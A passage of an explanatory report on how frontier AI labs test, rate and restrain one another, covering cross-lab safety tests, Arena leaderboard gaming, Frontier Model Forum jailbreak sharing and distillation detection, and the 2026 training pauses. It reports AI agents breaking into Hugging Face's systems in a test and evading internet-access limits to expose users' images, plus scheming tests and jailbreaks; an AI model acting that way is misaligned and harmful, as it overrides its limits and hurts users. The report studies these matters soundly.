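In August 2019 a federal judge dismissed the claims, ruling that NSS hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it, TechTarget reported. Symantec hadn't contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage. NSS filed a new version of its complaint in October, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm. NSS dropped the case on 3 December, before the judge had ruled on the new version. NSS Labs (2019) stressed that it had kept the right to sue again. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS pay its legal costs, and said that NSS should never have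 filed the suit, according to Law360. The case ended without a trial on whether the vendors had boycotted NSS.

TPC's members had reason to be strict with one another because their own scores looked better when a rival lost one. Security vendors had less reason, since a testing lab that finds holes in everyone's software can make the whole industry look bad. Frontier AI labs could be in either position, with a reason to expose one another if a safety test ranks their models and a shared reason to want an easier test if they all fail.

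### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) says it reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

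Neither company came out clearly ahead. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. In tests for deceptive scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

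Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. Of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved best. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

These comparisons are rough. OpenAI tested Claude with some prompts that its human testers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so this probably helped Claude's score. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. But the rival's tests did cover new areas. Anthropic's, for example, included whistleblowing, which OpenAI called a specialised area.

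The exercise also couldn't keep a dangerous model off the market, because every model in it was already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

The two companies later came close to a second round of testing, this time under a contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the proposed terms. Each company would again have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) relays in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

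Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles, including that a rival would learn where a model fails and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, which is called distillation. The labs already share information about Chinese distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But neither obstacle fits the reported terms very well, because paying customers already had API access to the same models.

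Liability is a more convincing explanation. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company sells it anyway, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who in July 2026 proposed that labs review one another's models before release, said the liability in such a case would be enormous. That risk would make a company take the warning seriously, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it from joining the tests.

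### Choosing the best score at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. Users write new prompts every day, so a lab can't simply teach its model the answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that labs could also gain an advantage by entering many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, seeing their scores in private and releasing only the best one. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began investigating it after noticing that Arena showed one of its models less often than its rivals'.

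Picking the best of several scores gives an inflated result, even if all the versions are identical. Suppose the random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 10 identical versions will score about 15 points above their true level, and the best of 27 about 20 points above.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a lab that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

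Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. In their simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

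But new votes correct only for luck. If the versions really differ, the lab also learns which one Arena's users prefer, and that advantage lasts. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps labs find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that labs will end up with models that are good at Arena and not much better at anything else. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment didn't measure performance on Arena itself.

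Meta's Llama 4 is a better-documented case of tuning. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters, and in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version and tightened its rules. The episode closely resembles the Oracle dispute, in which the council also wrote a rule only after someone had exposed the gap.

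As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets labs test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a lab then releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A lab that puts a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including scores for versions that labs later drop. Willison argues that keeping those scores hidden encourages labs to game the rankings.

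### Hidden questions at MLCommons

A joint body can make tuning to the test harder by keeping some of its questions secret. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities best known for its computer speed tests, does this in AILuminate, the safety benchmark it launched in December 2024. The benchmark has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and suicide. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. AI models judge the answers, and each system receives one of five grades, from poor to excellent. In October 2025 MLCommons added a trial test of resistance to jailbreaks.

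AILuminate mostly measures whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. It is much less informative about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack on its own or would deceive the people supervising it.

### Who should run the tests?

Outside evaluators can sometimes see more than a rival would. Anthropic released an independent review by the evaluation group METR when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR also reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety experiments on its open model, gpt-oss.

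| Who runs the test | Access | Independence | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival, as in the 2025 exchange | Models already on sale, with some safeguards relaxed | Has no reason to flatter the product, but may gain from criticising it | Good while the tests are unfamiliar, weaker once the other company has seen them |
| A joint body, such as TPC or MLCommons | Whatever the members agree to disclose | Members help write the rules | Depends on auditors or hidden questions |
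| An outsider with the company's permission, such as METR | Can include unpublished material | Doesn't sell a competing product, but may depend on the company for access | Can keep its tests secret, but the company may choose what it sees |
| An outsider without permission, such as NSS Labs | What a customer can buy | Doesn't need the company's approval | Tests the product customers get, unless the company blocks the purchase |

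Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, but many people doubted both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission may hesitate to publish a finding that could lead the lab to deny it access next time. The labs have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could face the same pressure.

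Rivals are useful critics because they don't depend on each other's goodwill, but a lab is unlikely to show a competitor its unreleased models. A test before release will therefore probably need an outsider with guaranteed access. After release, anyone who can buy access to the model can check whether it behaves like the one the lab submitted for testing.

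## What do the frontier AI labs share through the Frontier Model Forum?

Anthropic and OpenAI still exchange warnings about attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, although they abandoned their plan for a second round of tests on each other's models. They founded the Forum with Google and Microsoft in July 2023, as The Star reported in *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members for a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

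### Members, money and rules

xAI is the main American frontier lab that doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and no Chinese developer belongs either. xAI may have chosen not to join, or it may not meet the conditions on the Forum's membership page. To join, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also promise to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

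If the three years run from the date of joining, the founders' commitment ended in July 2026, and Amazon's and Meta's will end in May 2027. The published terms contain no rule on leaving early or on expelling a member. SEMATECH, by comparison, required members to give two years' notice before leaving.

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying. It is funded by members' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If six members had paid equal fees in 2025, each would have paid $500,000, half the smallest amount that any member of SEMATECH paid in a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

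Each company has one representative on the board, and most of the six work in policy or public affairs. The founders had promised an advisory board with a wider range of backgrounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. In 2024 the Forum's website still mentioned a global advisory board, but by September 2026 the description of the Forum's governance named only the executive director and the members' representatives.

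Much of the Forum's work is written guidance. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications* page. A March 2025 brief, for example, sorts biological safety test results into those that labs should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Members can ignore this advice without breaking any published rule.

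### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all six Forum members signed an agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Earlier, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

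The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

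Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that gets several models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Sharing is voluntary, so the company first decides whether to tell anyone. If it does, the information goes only to other members, who can try the prompt on their own models, adjust their filters, or train their models to refuse such requests.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. These limits should make companies more willing to share, but they are hard to enforce because a lab that learns how good a rival's model has become at biology can't forget it when planning its next model.

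In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by their agreement, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

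The Forum has not published how many warnings its members have exchanged, who sent them, or how many led to a fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six members contribute or one or two send most of the warnings. Even the members can't fully tell, because a company that receives nothing from a rival doesn't know whether the rival found nothing or withheld what it found.

None of the examples in the progress report clearly concerns a capability of one member's own model. That may be an accident of wording, but it also fits the members' incentives. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so its finder gives away little by sharing it, but a warning about a new capability would show rivals how far ahead the sender is. Such warnings would also matter most for any understanding to go slowly, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the temptation to race grows with the time a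 firm can hide its progress.

Knowing about a weakness doesn't guarantee that a company will fix it either. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared the cost of developing attacks on four models. For $58, its testers developed an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every area they tried. They found no such universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that developing one would probably cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks used material from public forums and code repositories, which any developer could have found without joining a consortium.

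### Cooperation against copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in April 2026. The competitors copy them by distillation, a technique labs also routinely use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum calls distillation adversarial when someone does it covertly and usually in breach of the lab's terms of use.

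The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several ways to copy a model. A copier may ask the model to write out its reasoning on hard science problems, correct a chain of reasoning, or grade answers and explain its criteria. Ordinary customers make the same requests, so a single company may struggle to tell copiers from customers.

Comparing records could help labs detect customers who are copying their models. Suppose each lab investigates any customer that sends more than 100,000 reasoning problems a month, and a copier sends 80,000 to each of three labs. No lab would investigate, but if the three compared payment details, they would find one customer sending 240,000.

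The Forum justifies this work on safety grounds. A copy can have much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and Meserole warned Congress that once a developer releases such a copy openly, anyone can misuse it. That danger is real, but the labs would have a good commercial reason to cooperate even if every copy were safe, because cheap copies take customers from the labs that paid to develop the originals.

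The timing suggests that commercial concerns at least helped set the agenda. Meserole's testimony cites a letter about Chinese competition that OpenAI sent to a House committee on 12 February 2026, and a report on distillation that Google released the same day. Anthropic published an account of distillation attacks on 23 February, the day the Forum released its brief.

Cooperation against copying comes closer than anything else the Forum does to serving a commercial interest that the members share, though Bloomberg named only three of the six as taking part. The members have more mixed interests in sharing jailbreaks. An attack carried out with one lab's model could bring tougher rules for all of them, but a rival's embarrassing failure can also win them customers. Fear of a common outside competitor also brought Symbian's founders together, but it didn't keep them together once their interests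 diverged. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that the labs would cooperate on safety measures that cost them sales.

### Reporting rules and jailbreak ratings

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage.

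The Forum wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly and give companies enough time to investigate before reporting. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other early warnings. If telling other labs about a near miss triggered a duty to tell the government, companies would share less. Broad definitions could also leave officials with too many unimportant reports.

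These are reasonable points, but the members would also benefit from narrower duties, since every report to an authority exposes a company to questions and possibly penalties. The brief cites nuclear power as an industry with useful lessons, but Peach Bottom's operator didn't act on INPO's confidential warnings about the plant. AI labs could likewise ignore early warnings that circulate only among themselves.

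In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on four things:

- how much capability it gives an attacker
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
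- how easy it is to discover

A jailbreak would presumably rate high if it were a short prompt that anyone could paste in to get working attack code, and low if it took an expert weeks to set up and yielded only textbook information. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the proposal to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws.

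In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave acknowledges that labs listen to outside researchers but criticizes them for disputing how serious the findings are, setting their own timetables for fixes and not guaranteeing that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers. An agreed scale could settle some of the disputes about severity. It wouldn't solve the other two problems, because a lab could accept a high rating and still decide for itself whether and when to act.

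Labs also have a commercial reason to want such a scale. If officials accepted a common one, a lab could use it to show that a newly reported jailbreak was too minor to justify pulling a product. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic published an earlier draft of such a scale on 30 June 2026, as it brought back Claude Fable 5, which US export controls had briefly taken off the market.

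The companies that helped write the scale also sell the products it will rate, as the database vendors did with their own benchmarks. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The announcement includes supporting statements from every member except Meta, but that omission alone doesn't show that Meta objects.

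### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing the Forum has to a research pool. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million and lists the donors, but not how much each gave.

The AI Safety Fund's first round awarded $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, awarded more than $5.2 million to 11. The second round drew over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, and it plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

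One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions from the research group SecureBio that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Another paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Tests like these are good candidates for pre-competitive research because every lab needs them and no lab sells them.

They also invite free riding. SecureBio's test is available to safety teams and academic researchers generally, so a company that gave nothing can use it. The fund may have avoided this problem because a few million dollars is little for companies of this size to pay for a useful test and some goodwill from regulators.

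### Does trust have to come first?

Critics of voluntary safety work object that it binds nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the labs' published safety frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The Forum has written much of its guidance for these frameworks. Legis1 reports that Democrats at the hearing where Meserole testified called the government's own voluntary scheme for access to frontier models dangerously insufficient. A similar objection applies to the Forum, which has no inspectors and no published penalties. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that three of the Forum's members are planning a separate Standards Authority.

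The Forum replies that trust has to come first, because companies will stop sharing if they fear that what they reveal will lead to penalties, lawsuits or lost business. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions, and asked for clearer guidance on what rivals may tell one another under antitrust law.

The Forum took 20 months from its launch to reach a signed agreement, so labs that had to start from nothing after a serious attack would lose valuable time. But labs give up little by sharing jailbreaks, so doing it tests their trust only lightly. Two labs might exchange warnings for years and still race each other when one is close to a breakthrough.

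If the Forum is right, the exchange should grow as trust grows. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier labs, and in May it was still working on this. Admitting xAI to the exchange would be a good sign, as would publishing even rough counts of warnings and fixes, which the Forum could do without revealing any jailbreak.

### What each lab keeps to itself

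The Forum's published terms leave the most expensive decisions with each company. Each member must have a review process that can delay a release, but the other members have no vote on whether to delay it. The members haven't pooled computing power for safety research, and they have no joint insurance or compensation fund to share the liability if one company's model contributes to a disaster.

This limits what even an honest warning can achieve. Suppose a lab finds a dangerous capability in a model shortly before release and tells the other five. If it then delays the release by a month and loses $200 million in sales, the others don't have to share the loss, even though the delay also protects them from the backlash that an accident would cause. The agreement also doesn't stop them from releasing their own models that month and taking its customers.

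## What have the AI labs said they will do if a rival does not follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their safety frameworks what they will do if a competitor is less careful than they are. These frameworks are published policies that describe which safeguards a model needs before the lab trains or releases it. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

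### The rival clauses

OpenAI added its clause in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

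Anthropic started with a firmer promise. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It kept that commitment through several revisions but dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

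The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three commitments about competitors, two of which concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

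- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
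- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful rival is two months behind, and a careless rival is three months behind. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't far enough ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases like this, but it hasn't promised to. One careless rival can therefore release Anthropic from its strictest commitment, even if the others are careful.

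The two companies also treat uncertainty about their rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic must delay only once it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter when a lab can't tell what the others are doing.

### Realism or advance permission?

Anthropic argues that its policy should be conditional because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful lab stops and the others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the lab would abandon under pressure.

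Conditional promises can also sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but only if ending cooperation would hurt the rival. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, it might win back some customers from a careless competitor, but it would also increase the chance of an accident that hurts every lab and the public. A firm that skimps on safety because it doesn't believe in the danger would hardly be deterred by a higher risk of an accident.

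Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. One worry is that several such clauses could weaken safeguards across the industry. If three labs spent 10%, 8% and 3% of their computing power on safeguards, the first two could each cut their share to about 4% and still truthfully say they were safer than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

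The clauses would look more like ordinary conditional cooperation if an outside body decided when a rival was not cooperating. Each lab now judges both its rivals and itself, which makes it too easy to find a reason to relax its commitments.

### What the labs offered in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It thought a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he doubted this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The day before Anthropic's statement, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately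 set the rules.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The letter didn't commit any of the companies to slow down, though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

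By early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI also said it was willing to work with other labs even without government support, which went further than its position in June.

Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought this agreement would partly depend on government help for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

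His rivals replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order:

- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". He had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
- Altman agreed in the early afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier".
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

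None of these replies included a date, a limit or a promise to stop anything. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. Within days, OpenAI did match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would find it difficult to get every frontier developer to settle on one.

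### What they did

The labs' actual pauses were unilateral. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and there were early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

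OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the largest planned run remained on hold afterward. Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The company's new monitoring also required ongoing computing power, equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it monitored.

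Anthropic disclosed about two weeks later that it had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after incidents of its own. In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one of them, an agent got around limits on its internet access and exposed users' images.

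Anthropic's next step, which didn't follow an incident, was to put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also called for laws to control the pace of AI. He said the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that anyone would need to run a stolen copy. The delay will be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

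Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

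A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as its confidence in safety grew. They wanted common standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind, but didn't explain who would enforce them.

| Lab | What it offered or endorsed | Condition | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coordinated slowdown | Other leading labs take part and can prove it | Paused some training in the summer, delayed pretraining in November |
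| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | None | Began working with them |
| OpenAI | Coordinated pacing and a limit on capabilities | Common standards | Paused some training in August and September |
| Google | The direction of Amodei's September plan | Details still to settle | Signed the White House accord, as all five labs did |
| xAI | Amodei's September argument | None given | Signed the accord |
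| Meta | Its chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown | | Signed the accord |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding separately. The pauses show that a lab will stop for a few weeks after a frightening incident, even if its rivals don't. They give much less evidence about whether it would stop for longer when nothing has gone wrong.

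### How much does six weeks matter?

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

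The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic's other research continues. If six more weeks of research shortened a training run from 100 days to 80, the model would be finished 22 days late instead of 42. The company can also keep improving its existing models, and its rivals haven't stopped.

Lifland is more enthusiastic about the waiting period. AI research increasingly depends on the newest models, so each wait slows the work on the next model, and the delays add up. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If that requirement started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the first milestone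 by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can hurt a company whose rivals are close behind and still do little to slow the industry. Investors didn't seem worried about the harm to Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have contributed.

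### What would an inspector have to see?

Outsiders can't easily confirm any of these pauses. After OpenAI's August announcement, some people online suggested that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, wondering whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought that such a public deception would lead someone to blow the whistle.

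Seeing that a run starts in January is the easy part. An inspector would also need to know:

- **What the lab had planned.** Only schedules and computing reservations from before the announcement can show that the run would otherwise have started in November.
- **What the chips did instead.** A lab could delay its largest run and use the same chips for experiments that make the run faster once it starts.
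- **What the staff did.** A researcher who moves to an alignment team may still be working on methods that make models more capable.
- **Who used the new model.** A waiting period means little unless someone can check internal logs for capabilities research that relied on the model too early.

Testing a finished product would not reveal most of this, which is why Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verification. He wants them to examine the training process as well as completed models, and the plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops. They would also have to report a breach early enough for the other labs to respond.

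Limits on capability also need a common measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what models gain by reasoning step by step. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

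### Who gains from a slowdown?

In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their campaign was just another attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition.

Sacks's suspicion makes more sense for a coordinated slowdown than for a unilateral one. A lab with a three-month lead loses half of it by delaying six weeks alone, but keeps all of it if every lab delays, and may extend it if smaller firms struggle to meet the new rules. Anthropic's November delay therefore partly weakens his case, but its proposed legislation could still favour the leaders. Another critic, Mowshowitz (2026), argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than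 people), and that this pushes its rivals to race as well, even if it sets a good example on safety.

Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and he now estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China down by other means, such as export controls.

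But the lead may not give Amodei enough time for the alignment research he wants. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By his own figures, American labs could rarely take that long without falling behind, unless China also slowed down or export controls lengthened the lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

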